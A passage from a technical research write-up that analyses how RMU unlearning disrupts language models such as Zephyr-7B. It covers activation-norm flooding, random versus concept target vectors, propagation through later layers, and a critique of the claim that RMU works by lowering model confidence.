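for any $\epsilon$ above a small threshold. With $d = 4096$, the cosine stays within 0.05 of zero at least 98.8% of the time. But the proof assumes that $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere on the sphere, and RMU's draws don't satisfy that. Their cosine with a concept vector is about 0.87 times that concept's cosine with the all-ones vector, plus a small random remainder. If the entries of the concept vector average out to about zero, the conclusion survives. If they lean to one side, every RMU target will share some of that concept, whichever vector the program happens to draw.

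The failed run with redrawn vectors suggests which kind of draw the addition experiments used. With RMU's draws, the average vector $m$ has a length of about 0.87, so redrawing at every step would still flood the model with a long all-ones vector, and WMDP accuracy should have collapsed. It didn't, and the activations stayed where they were. The most likely explanation is that the vectors in that test averaged to zero. If the other random additions used the same kind of draw, flooding works with or without the large all-ones part, which is some evidence for the norm account.

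The geometry also changes how to interpret a result from another model. In *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, a post based on an undergraduate thesis, duahaulaplanh (2026) applied RMU to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and extracted two directions from the unlearned model, one associated with nonsense answers on biology questions and the other with nonsense answers on cybersecurity questions. At many layers, the two had a cosine above 0.8. That looks remarkably high for directions in thousands of dimensions, and duahaulaplanh took it as a sign that the model had learned a single mechanism for both subjects.

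Two independent RMU targets already have a cosine of 0.75. If the Gemma run drew a separate vector for each subject, most of the reported agreement between the extracted directions existed before training, and only the excess over 0.75 needs explaining. If both subjects shared one target, successful training would produce a high cosine anyway. The model may well use a common mechanism, but this cosine is poor evidence for it. A much better test would be to train toward two targets at right angles and see whether the extracted directions still agree.

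### Alignment grows with the coefficient

In ordinary RMU, the length and direction of the activations change together. As the coefficient $c$ increases, the cosine between $u$ and Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text rises until it peaks at 1.0. Any harm seen at a larger $c$ could come from longer activations or from better-aligned ones, and RMU runs alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

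The mathematical argument that Dang and colleagues give for this trend is weak. It approximates the layers after the edit by their Jacobian $J$, a matrix that says how small changes in their input alter their output, and asks which coefficient would disturb that output least. With $\hat h$ for the average activation on the forget set and $\epsilon$ for a small error, the answer is

$$c = \frac{\|J(\hat h - \epsilon)\|}{\|Ju\|}\,\cos\!\big(Ju,\, J(\hat h - \epsilon)\big).$$

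The paper takes this to mean that $c$ and the alignment are positively correlated. But the formula gives the best coefficient for activations that already exist, whereas in RMU the experimenter fixes the coefficient and training changes the activations. Also, a larger $c$ implies a larger cosine only if the fraction in front stays the same. The geometry of flooding predicts the same trend with fewer assumptions.

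An activation that pointed exactly along the all-ones vector would have a cosine of 0.87 with any vector RMU might draw, so values up to 0.87 can arise even if the model has learned nothing about its particular $u$. With large coefficients, the cosine for Zephyr-7B peaks at 1.0, above this level, so the model does learn the specific vector.

### Direction and what the model then says

The vector's direction affects what a model writes far more clearly than it affects the model's WMDP score. The next table shows results for Zephyr-7B with vectors added at layer 7. Each row compares the original model, a model trained with a random vector and a model trained with the matching concept vector on a test of the behaviour the concept stands for.

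| Concept vector | What the test measures | Original | Random vector | Concept vector | WMDP with concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA questions answered correctly (one right option) | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 28.2% |
| Positive sentiment | Negative film reviews labelled positive | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% | 26.5% |
| Refusal | Harmless instructions refused | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
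| Naming a capital | Capital given when the prompt is only a country and "Label:" | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% | 27.4% |
| Japanese | Continuations of English text that contain Japanese | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25.1% |

The last column barely changes from row to row, but the behaviour changes with the vector. *Beyond Forgetting* describes a concept vector as flooding the residual stream with a structured signal and a random vector as flooding it with noise, which fits the table well. The vector's length makes the original content hard to use, and its direction determines how the later layers respond.

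All these tests used harmless prompts, on which the activations were supposed to stay unchanged, so the vector must also be affecting subjects that aren't hazardous. Llama-3-8B is an extreme case. With the refusal vector, it refused 100% of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%, although its MMLU score hardly changed. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, including "I do not". This measure is crude, but it doesn't account for such a large increase.

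A random vector isn't always neutral. In one run with a random vector added, Mistral-7B gave a reply that was neither "positive" nor "negative" to 93.2% of positive film reviews. In another, it classified 93.9% of negative reviews correctly. WMDP accuracy was about 25% in both runs. The difference could come from the reviews or from which random vector was drawn. If the vectors caused it, two directions that damage hazardous answers equally can differ greatly in how much they damage other tasks.

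On hazardous questions, a random target tends to produce incoherent answers, like Zephyr-7B's fragments, rather than sensible refusals. The Gemma-2-2B model in duahaulaplanh's post was more fluent. When asked why modern strains of the tuberculosis bacterium are more virulent than ancient ones, it produced a numbered list that alternated between calling the modern strains more virulent and less virulent.

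*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) proposes ReVa (Refusal Vector Alignment), a variant of RMU that uses a refusal vector as its target to make the model admit that it doesn't know. To get the vector, the researchers gave the model 20 questions it could not answer, about impossible events, undiscovered entities and future discoveries, and averaged its activations at each layer. They got the best results at layer 18, much deeper than RMU's usual edit. ReVa can't isolate the effect of direction, because each pass through its training data also includes 4,800 question-and-answer examples written to teach refusal on the forgotten subjects. The average also contains whatever the 20 questions share, such as their format, whereas the concept vectors in *Beyond Forgetting* come from a contrast between two groups of prompts.

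Selective forgetting comes from training, which changes layers 5 to 7 so that they write the vector only for some inputs. The vector's length and direction affect only what happens once it is there, so a vector with the right meaning isn't enough on its own. When Dang and his co-authors added the truth vector at inference to copies of Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B without further training, TruthfulQA scores improved as the coefficient rose, but accuracy on WMDP and MMLU either stayed the same or fell together.

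### Can a model forget without the extra length?

RMU produces long activations by design, but other methods can produce them unintentionally. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, examined losses that have no target vector and simply make the activations on hazardous text less similar to the original ones. An earlier method, Circuit Breakers, measures that similarity by the cosine. Sondej and Yang noticed that training can lower the cosine either by removing the original content or by leaving it in place and adding a large vector in an unrelated direction.

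If the content has length 2, adding a vector of length 19.9 at right angles to it lowers the cosine between the old and new activations from 1 to 0.1, but their dot product stays at 4. A loss based on the dot product therefore doesn't reward flooding. The dot product can fall only if the original content shrinks or reverses direction.

Sondej and Yang compared these losses on Llama-3.1-8B. Training with the cosine loss tended to lengthen the activations, and for the same amount of unlearning it disrupted the model much more than the dot-product loss did. Unlike RMU, their method filters out representations common to many texts before computing each weight update. Adding a long vector is one way to stop a model from answering hazardous questions, and it was effective on Zephyr-7B. But a model can also lose the ability to answer them when the loss does not reward longer activations, and in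 this experiment the damage to its other abilities was smaller.

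## How does the disturbance arise and travel to the output?

In Zephyr-7B, the long vector that degrades hazardous answers has to come from the weights that training changed, which are the MLP output matrices of layers 5, 6 and 7. Each column of an output matrix belongs to one neuron, so the activation that leaves layer 7 is

$$h(t) = r(t) + \sum_i a_i(t)\,w_i.$$

Here $r(t)$ is the residual stream just before the MLP adds its output, $a_i(t)$ is the firing strength of neuron $i$ at token $t$, and $w_i$ is that neuron's column.

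### How neurons come to write the vector

For one hazardous passage, the gradient of the forget loss with respect to a column is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{2}{n_f}\sum_t a_i(t)\,\big(h(t) - c\,u\big).$$

Gradient descent moves the column in the opposite direction. The more strongly a neuron fires on hazardous text, the more training pushes its column toward $c\,u$, and if it never fires on such text, its column gets no push. If the neuron also fires on Wikitext, it starts to write the vector there too, and the retain loss pulls its column back. Neurons that fire on virology or exploit code but rarely on encyclopedia articles therefore write most of the vector.

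Writing a vector of length 6.5 probably takes many neurons. Dang and colleagues trained for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. AdamW rarely moves a weight by much more than the learning rate in one step, so each entry of a column can move by about 0.025 in total, and a column of 4,096 entries by about 1.6. Reaching 6.5 therefore requires either many neurons or a few that fire strongly.

The 2024 research note on Zephyr-7B suggested that this retraining also costs the neurons their old function, though its author's checks were inconclusive.

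The gradient makes this loss of function plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The $c\,u$ part of the gradient only adds to a neuron's column, so a neuron whose column changes from $w$ to $w + \delta$ still writes everything it wrote before, plus some of the new vector. Only the $h(t)$ part removes anything, because it moves each column against the activations of the tokens on which the neuron fires. Once the neurons together write most of $c\,u$, the remaining gradient is mainly the original content, and further training starts to erase that content. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that RMU's gradient has large components along the principal directions of the activations, in which they vary most from text to text. Any erasure would probably start with those broad directions and reach narrower details later, if at all.

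### What triggers the vector

duahaulaplanh's thesis work on Gemma-2-2B looked for the features that help to build the vector. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry has a direction in activation space and a label based on the text that activates it.

duahaulaplanh took the dot product of the model's activation with an estimate of the injected direction, then computed its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5. These gradients were summed over tokens and averaged over hazardous questions. The result is the small change at layer 5 that would most increase the activation's component along the injected direction a few layers later. duahaulaplanh then compared this change with every dictionary entry by cosine similarity.

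In the original model, the best matches were generic, with labels about C++ memory management and statistical terms. In the unlearned model, the labels included "words related to infectious diseases" and "terms related to medical imaging". We would expect this from the gradient formula for the columns, since neurons that already respond to disease are the easiest to retrain.

A high cosine means only that adding the feature would lengthen the vector, not that the feature is active on the questions or that the model would answer correctly without it. duahaulaplanh chose layer 5 by trial and studied only one small model. The label about medical imaging hints that the trigger is coarse, because imaging has little to do with dangerous pathogens.

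*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) describes a method that builds a similar detector and vector without retraining the model. Whenever a chosen feature is active, the method forces it to a large negative value, which adds a multiple of that feature's vector to the stream. To test whether the choice of vector matters, the researchers kept the detector but forced a randomly chosen feature to a negative value instead. This weakened the unlearning in gemma-2-2b-it, and they concluded that the specific vectors contribute more than general disruption. The result is another reason not to assume that direction matters as little in every model as it does in Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B.

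Neutralising the injected component in Zephyr-7B and Gemma-2-2B restored much of the lost accuracy but not all of it, so the vector is not the whole cause. duahaulaplanh attributes the rest to diffuse changes in the weights, but nobody has yet identified those changes. Two candidates are neurons that lost their old function and the altered firing in layers 6 and 7.

### Up the residual stream

After layer 7, the vector can reach the output by two routes. The residual stream carries it upward at the same token, where it becomes part of every later layer's input. It can also affect later tokens through attention.

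On the first route, the cosine similarity between the activations of the original and unlearned Zephyr-7B drops sharply at the output of layer 7, according to the 2024 research note.

What should happen above that point depends on the later layers. Suppose they write exactly what they wrote in the original model, while an added vector of length 6.5 stays in the stream at right angles to everything else. If the original activation has length $n$, the cosine between the two models is $n/\sqrt{n^2 + 6.5^2}$:

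| Length of the original activation | Cosine between the two models |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 6.5 | 0.71 |
| 13 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.95 |

If later layers wrote the same thing as before, the two models' activations would become more similar toward the output, because activations lengthen with depth. The cosine between them would already be back to 0.71 at about layer 11. For the activations to stay far apart in the upper layers, those layers must write something different.

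*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) compares RMU with a method called ELM by measuring activation norms on the forget set at each layer. Both methods produce abnormal activations in the early layers. With ELM, the norms return to normal in the middle layers, but with RMU they stay abnormal through every layer. A leftover vector of length 6.5, at right angles to an activation of length 20, would increase the norm by only 5%, to 21.0. So if the late norms are clearly abnormal, the later layers' own output has probably changed.

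In the same comparison, linear probes recovered little knowledge from either model at any layer. ELM therefore causes a similar loss of knowledge without the lasting disturbance. The researchers hypothesize that RMU's late disturbance affects fluency, which would make it more relevant to the gibberish than to the wrong multiple-choice answers.

The disturbance may also change form as it travels. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) had original and unlearned models write 100-token answers to 3,000 MMLU questions, then compared their activations along the main directions of variation. RMU shifted the output of some MLPs, but the final layer's activations showed no clear shift along those directions. UMAP, a nonlinear mapping technique, separated the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B more clearly at that layer. The questions were harmless, so the vector should have been weak or absent.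 Still, the result suggests that a fixed displacement in the early layers doesn't have to stay fixed on its way to the output.

### Across to later tokens

On the second route, attention can spread the trigger to later tokens, up to layer 7. In a sentence about a virus, attention passes information from the virus's name to the word "the" after it. Neurons in layers 5 to 7 may then fire at "the" as well and write the vector there. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) compares RMU to a step function because, once the model detects a hazardous concept, the activations of all later tokens in the prompt are distorted.

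From layer 8 upward, attention can also spread the vector itself. For example, a head in layer 8 might attend equally to four tokens, two of which carry the vector. With the earlier example's content of length 2 and vector of length 6.5, normalisation leaves each of those two tokens with 0.29 units of content and 0.96 units of the vector. Before the head applies its own matrices, each of the two contributes 0.07 units of content to the average, instead of the usual 0.25, and together they contribute 0.48 units of the vector. A token that reads from this head therefore receives a large disturbance even if no neuron wrote the vector at its own position.

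Attention only carries information forward, so the tokens before the first hazardous word keep roughly their usual activations, and later tokens can still draw on them. But everything the model writes, including its answer, comes after the hazardous part. The model chooses an answer letter at the last token of the prompt, which the disturbance can reach through that token's own activations and through attention to earlier disturbed tokens.

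### How strongly do the later layers react?

Dang and colleagues measured this with noise sensitivity, defined as

$$\Phi\big(g^{(l:k)}\big) = \frac{\big\|g^{(l:k)}(\hat h + \xi) - g^{(l:k)}(\hat h)\big\|^2}{\big\|g^{(l:k)}(\hat h)\big\|^2}.$$

Here $\hat h$ is the average activation on the forget set at layer $l$, and $\xi$ is a fixed noise vector. A value of 0.25 means the noise moves the output of layer $k$ by half that output's length. In the original versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, deeper layers were less sensitive, though the values differed between models. The paper's interpretation is that deeper layers are more robust and need more noise to produce the same amount of randomness in the output.

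Part of the decline may be dilution. Suppose a noise vector of length 1 travels up the stream unchanged while the stream grows from length 2 to length 20. The sensitivity then falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. Dilution still protects the output, because the normalisation before the unembedding matrix discards length and keeps direction. But we can't tell from a falling curve alone whether the layers reduce the noise or the stream just grows larger. Plotting the numerator separately would help distinguish the two. The average $\hat h$ is also an artificial input, since the model never computes it for a real token.

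In the unlearned Zephyr-7B, by contrast, sensitivity to noise added at layer 7 was lowest at layer 8, immediately after the edit. Flooding predicts this low value, because noise of length 1 gives a sensitivity of 0.25 on an activation of length 2 but only 0.02 on one of length 6.80. The higher values in later layers are harder to explain, because dilution should have reduced the sensitivity further. The propagation account requires later layers to amplify small differences instead of damping them, and the higher values suggest that they do in the unlearned model, though the evidence is one curve from one model.

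### A coefficient that is best for the wrong purpose

Dang and colleagues go on to describe unlearning as minimising noise sensitivity, and they derive the best coefficient from that. They choose the noise $\xi = c\,u + \epsilon - \hat h$, so that adding it to the average activation gives the target vector plus a small error $\epsilon$. The layers above the edit are too complicated to write out in terms of $c$. The derivation therefore replaces them with their Jacobian $J$ at the original input, which turns the problem into

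$$\min_c\; \frac{\big\|J(c\,u + \epsilon) - J\hat h\big\|^2}{\big\|J\hat h\big\|^2}.$$

With $v = \epsilon - \hat h$ and $A = J^\top J$, the numerator becomes a parabola in $c$:

$$c^2\,u^\top A u + 2c\,u^\top A v + v^\top A v.$$

The denominator doesn't depend on $c$, so the lowest point is where the derivative of the numerator is zero:

$$c^* = -\frac{u^\top A v}{u^\top A u} = \frac{(Ju)\cdot J(\hat h - \epsilon)}{\|Ju\|^2}.$$

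This is the cosine formula from the previous section in another form. Geometrically, $c^*$ projects $J(\hat h - \epsilon)$ onto $Ju$, so $c^*Ju$ is the multiple of $Ju$ closest to $J(\hat h - \epsilon)$.

The algebra is correct, but the goal is odd, because RMU is supposed to change the output on hazardous text and this calculation finds the coefficient that changes it least. Suppose we ignore $\epsilon$, $J$ leaves every vector unchanged, and $\hat h$ has a length of 2 and a cosine of 1/64 with $u$, which is typical for a uniformly random direction. The objective is then smallest at a coefficient of $2/64$, or about 0.03, where it is 0.9998, compared with 1 at a coefficient of zero. The coefficient that works in Zephyr-7B, 6.5, is far from this minimum and gives an objective of about 11.5.

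The paper describes $\hat h$ as fixed, which conflicts with another interpretation, that $\hat h$ moves toward $c\,u$ during training and the objective falls because the two points meet. Under that interpretation, the formula also couldn't identify a good coefficient, because substituting $\hat h - \epsilon = c\,u$ gives $c^* = c$ for every coefficient.

The goal in *Forget What Comes Next*, that activations should carry no information about the next token, suits the purpose better. But its proof that RMU's loss bounds this information measures both quantities at the final layer, and RMU usually edits a much earlier one. If the activations at layer 7 are close together but not identical, layers 8 to 31 can separate them again. How far they separate depends on how sensitive those layers are to changes near $c\,u$, which a Jacobian computed at the original activation doesn't measure.

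### Small pushes and large ones

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but RMU's change is large. In the worked example, the distance from the original activation to the target is 6.80, or 3.4 times the activation's own length. Over such a distance, a language model's output often doesn't change in proportion to the input.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. They recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at that word after the first layer, then ran the model on the mixtures $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. One pair began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in". As $\alpha$ rose, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For pairs with similar endings, such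 as "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. They tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper with training, and there were almost no jumps in models with random weights. They also mixed activations after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the depth at which researchers usually apply RMU to Zephyr-7B. The curves were smoother there, but the jump was still clear.

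*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, from a 2025 research fellowship, traces the effect inside GPT-2 Large. The flat areas become flatter with each layer between the change and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed them, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. They also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so they don't depend on normalisation. The MLPs' Jacobians were much larger at the jumps. This is a serious problem for a derivation that uses the Jacobian at a normal activation, which probably lies in a flat area, to predict what happens far outside it.

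Those experiments moved activations toward other real activations, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim tested random directions on GPT-2 small. He rotated an early activation while keeping its length constant, and the output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This tolerance was missing when he started from an artificial random activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes the findings as evidence of an error-correction mechanism that suppresses small amounts of noise. Heimersheim warned that the explanation could be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unfamiliar inputs.

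If Zephyr-7B's tolerance is also about 40 degrees, RMU's rotation exceeds it. Adding a vector of length $c$ at right angles to content of length $n$ rotates the activation by $\arctan(c/n)$, which is 73 degrees when $c = 6.5$ and $n = 2$. The rotation is more than 45 degrees whenever the content is shorter than the vector, as in the early layers of Zephyr-7B. The 40-degree limit is only a rough guide because it comes from a much smaller and older model.

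The "ablation" runs with random vectors on Zephyr-7B allow a crude check. If training reached its targets, their estimated pushes correspond to these rotations:

| Rotation (arithmetic) | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0° (original model) | 54.4 |
| 32° | 52.1 |
| 38° | 50.2 |
| 47° | 47.9 |
| 55° | 43.8 |
| 62° | 37.7 |

Accuracy falls by 4.2 points over the first 38 degrees and by 12.5 points over the next 24. The decline speeds up, but there is no sudden drop. Even if each question failed suddenly, thousands of them failing at different angles could average out to a curve like this.

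Tolerance is much lower for some models and tasks. According to *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), the largest push that kept Qwen2.5-7B within 5 points of its usual accuracy on a multiplication task was 1% of the residual stream's norm. A push of that size at right angles to the activation rotates it by about half a degree. The paper's steering vectors typically come from contrasting two groups of prompts, so they may act on directions that the model uses. Multiplication is also easy to disrupt, because a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. GPT-2's tolerance to random noise is therefore weak evidence of how well a model tolerates a meaningful vector on a precise task.

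Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but named Gemma as a notable exception. But in duahaulaplanh's experiments, RMU lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on WMDP-Biology from 58.8% to 25.6%. Unless the two Gemma models differ in this respect, RMU can work in a model without clear stable regions, so the regions can't be essential to the damage. They may still help to explain why small pushes have so little effect in other models.

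Later layers can also correct some large displacements. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved a language model's activations to various points at different depths and tracked them through the remaining layers. The activations returned toward their usual path more reliably after a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23 than after one at layer 0 or 31. This recovery may not extend to steering at layer 7 with a random vector three times as long as the activation. The paper moved activations along the main directions in which they naturally vary. The later layers processed such variation throughout training, but they did not process random displacements of that size.

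Heimersheim's artificial starting points may be the closer match for RMU. If the area around $c\,u$ also lacks a flat region, the remaining differences between prompts could grow through the later layers. This would fit both the rising sensitivity above layer 8 and the gibberish that varies from prompt to prompt. The logits would then combine a fixed response to the vector with distorted information from the question.

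## Does the model become unsure, and is its output distribution flat?

In the confidence account, the output also has two parts: a fixed response to the vector and a remainder that varies by prompt. Dang and colleagues derive how the remainder would affect the logits if it were random noise, and they attribute the wrong or nonsensical answers to low confidence.

The idea comes from research on classifiers, which tend to give lower softmax probabilities and lower maximum logits on inputs they misclassify and on inputs unlike their training data. Language models also tend to be less confident in the multiple-choice answers they get wrong. But these are correlations, and low confidence can't lower a multiple-choice score on its own. Suppose the logits for the letters A to D are 10, 8, 8 and 8, and A is correct. Dividing them all by ten gives 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and A's share of the probability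 among the four letters drops from 71% to 29%. The distribution over the letters is now nearly flat, but A still has the highest logit, so the scoring program still marks the answer correct.

So for accuracy to fall to 25%, the model's ranking of the answer letters has to stop depending on the question. A model could remain very confident when this happens, and it could also become very unsure while its ranking still depends on the question.

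### From the assumption to the logits

The derivation assumes that training has worked almost perfectly. At the edited layer, every token of a hazardous passage has the activation

$$h^{(l)} = c\,u + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \eta I).$$

The error $\epsilon$ is a small random vector. Its entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance $\eta$. Because $c\,u$ is the same for every token and the error has nothing to do with the text, the activation no longer depends on the earlier tokens. Write $g$ for all the layers above the edit and $W$ for the unembedding matrix. The logits are then

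$$z \approx W g(c\,u + \epsilon).$$

The layers in $g$ are too complicated for an exact treatment, but since $\epsilon$ is small, a first-order expansion should be close:

$$g(c\,u + \epsilon) \approx g(c\,u) + J\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of $g$ at the target vector $c\,u$, not at the original activation as in the analysis of the best coefficient. A linear function of a normally distributed vector is also normally distributed, so

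$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(W g(c\,u),\; \eta\, W J J^\top W^\top\big).$$

The first term is the mean, a list with one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The second is the covariance matrix, which describes how far each logit typically varies from its mean and which logits vary together. For example, if a token's logit changes by 3 per unit of the first entry of $\epsilon$, by 4 per unit of the second, and not at all with the others, its variance is $(3^2 + 4^2)\eta = 25\eta$.

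The proof simplifies the covariance of the logits. Attention lets the upper layers read every token's activation, and each token has its own error, so the covariance should include a contribution from each token. The logits would still be normal with the same mean.

The assumption about $\epsilon$ matters more. Under flooding, the remainder is the original content, which may be nearly a third as long as the target vector. A first-order expansion may not be accurate for a remainder that large, and the variation in the logits would carry information about the question.

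### A fixed output need not be flat

Under the assumption, the mean $W g(c\,u)$ is the same for every hazardous prompt on a subject. If the errors are small, the model therefore nearly always outputs the same letter, as it would under exact replacement. This explains why accuracy falls to about chance without assuming anything about the model's confidence.

The proposition does not require the mean to be flat. In Zephyr-7B, the mean is a list of 32,000 numbers that the upper layers compute from an activation unlike any they received in their original training, and one of those numbers could be far higher than the rest. For example, the proposition would still hold if the model gave a line break a probability of 0.99 after every hazardous prompt.

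*One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for image classifiers. It moves the features of every image in the forget set to a single point, as RMU does with activations, but uses the origin instead of a random point. A classifier's last step multiplies the features by a weight matrix, so features near zero give logits near zero, apart from any bias terms. Equal logits give equal probabilities, and Jung and colleagues prove that their contraction drives the output toward maximum entropy.

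RMU's target is a long vector at an early layer, so that proof doesn't apply. Even if an activation were near the origin, the final normalisation in a model like Zephyr-7B would stretch it to the standard length. Moving all activations to one point makes the outputs similar, but they are flat only if the point is specially chosen.

The noise term doesn't flatten the output distribution either. If two tokens both have a mean logit of 0, and noise independently adds 2 to or subtracts 2 from each with equal probability, the higher logit is 2 in three cases out of four and −2 in the fourth. Its average is therefore 1, which is above the highest mean logit of 0. With any number of tokens, noise with mean zero can never lower the average highest logit below the highest mean logit, because the maximum is a convex function.

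Entropy shows the effect on the whole distribution. It measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and $2^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. A flat distribution over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of 15.0 bits. If we add independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$ to equal logits, the entropy falls to roughly

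$$H \approx \log_2 V - 0.72\,s^2,$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $s$ is not too large. That gives 14.2 bits for $s = 1$ and 8.5 bits for $s = 3$, because some tokens get ahead by luck. Randomness in the logits from prompt to prompt can therefore make each individual distribution sharper.

### Does a larger coefficient make the logits more random?

Dang and colleagues suggest that it could. They start from the rule that multiplying a random quantity by $c$ multiplies its variance by $c^2$:

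$$\mathrm{Var}(c\,u) = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

But $u$ stays fixed once training starts, so $c\,u$ has no variance within any one trained model. The formula describes how much the targets would differ between separately trained models and is irrelevant to how one model's logits vary between prompts.

In models that use RMSNorm, a larger coefficient probably has the opposite effect, if the size of the error stays the same. The next sublayer receives the activation rescaled to a standard length. For large $c$ and an error at right angles to $u$, that input is approximately

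$$\sqrt{d}\,\Big(u + \frac{\epsilon}{c}\Big),$$

leaving out the learned gains. Doubling the coefficient halves the effect of the error. With an error of length 2, the ratio of error to target is 0.31 at $c = 6.5$ and 0.15 at $c = 13$. Different hazardous prompts should then lead to more similar logits, not more random ones. The error may of course grow with $c$ if training has trouble reaching a distant target.

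### The MaxLogit experiment

The researchers tested the confidence account directly on all 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They gave each question, without worked examples, to the original Zephyr-7B and to versions trained with RMU at layer 7 with different coefficients. Each model generated 30 tokens per question by greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. The researchers recorded that logit, which they call MaxLogit, at each step, for a total of 97,800 values per model.

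The original model's values were widely spread, while the RMU model's were more concentrated, roughly normal, and peaked at a lower value. Dang and colleagues take the lower peak as evidence of lower confidence.

The narrower spread is consistent with the proposition's fixed mean, since prompts that lead to similar logits also have similar highest logits. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the logits have become more random. The noise term cannot explain the lower peak, because noise can only raise the average maximum. If the proposition is right, the peak is lower because $W g(c\,u)$ happens to have a lower maximum than the original model's logits, which the proposition does not predict.

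The normal shape is also interesting because, under the proposition, each logit is normally distributed, but the highest of many logits generally isn't unless the same token nearly always has the highest logit. A model that writes the same thing over and over would meet that condition.

The comparison also mixes the difference between the models with a difference in text, because the models continue different texts after the first token. Fluent text alternates between steps with almost no choice, such as the second half of a long word, and steps with a lot of choice, such as the start of a sentence. Some of the original model's wide spread probably comes from this alternation. Also, only a few of a reply's 30 tokens contain the answer to the question, so most of the recorded values concern other text. A cleaner test would give both models the same text and compare their logits at the same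 position.

Even then, MaxLogit would be a poor measure of confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, as these invented cases with four tokens show:

| Logits | MaxLogit | Gap between the first two | Probability of the top token | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 5, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
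| 10, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.0 |

MaxLogit halves from the first row to the second, but every probability stays the same. In the third row, the more confident model has the lower MaxLogit.

A shift like the one between the first two rows could easily happen in an unlearned model. Each logit is the dot product of the final activation and that token's row of the unembedding matrix. If the final activation moves in a direction that has a negative dot product with most rows, most logits fall together. The injected vector, or the later layers' response to it, might move the final activation this way, but the MaxLogit plots can't distinguish the resulting drop in logits from a real loss of confidence.

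### Measuring uncertainty directly

Measuring the entropy, the probability of the top token and the gap between the two largest logits would show whether the model is unsure and its output distribution is flat. The gap determines the ratio of the top two tokens' probabilities, $p_1/p_2 = e^{z_1 - z_2}$, so a gap of 2 makes the top token 7.4 times as likely as the second.

Some evidence suggests that entropy is higher when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports much higher entropy on fictitious knowledge than on memorised facts. Entropy separated the two better than the top probability did, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.94 versus 1.51.

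Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, used unlearning to create uncertainty on purpose. They wanted to train a probe to estimate, from a model's activations, how likely its answer is to be right. Such a probe learns little if the model gets every training question right. They therefore made a copy of the model unlearn easy questions, trained the probe on the copy's activations and applied it to the original model. The probe should work well only if the copy's artificial uncertainty resembles the original's real uncertainty.

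They tested RMU in a small comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 200 graduate-level science questions and 200 school science questions. The first column below is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The second is the gap between the probe's confidence and the model's accuracy.

| Training of the probe's source model | Ranking right above wrong | Calibration error |
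|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.687 | 0.230 |
| RMU | 0.679 | 0.172 |
| NPO | 0.611 | 0.266 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.748 | 0.077 |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to forget. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, makes that text less probable than it is under a frozen copy of the model. With RMU, the probe's confidence came closer to the actual accuracy, but the probe got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the difference of 0.008 in the first column is well within the error for 400 questions. A general drop in the probe's confidence could explain the better calibration. These results are weak evidence that RMU's disturbance has little in common with ordinary uncertainty. They are also indirect, because Hager and colleagues tested the probe on the original model and did not report the entropy of the RMU model's own output.

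We might expect a model steered toward a random vector to bear little resemblance to one that can't answer a question, since the vector has no connection with how the model handles such questions. *Beyond Forgetting* describes an alternative by Shen and colleagues, who use questions about fictitious entities to find the region of activation space where the model can't answer but still writes coherently, then move the activations for hazardous questions there.

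### Less certain, but far from flat

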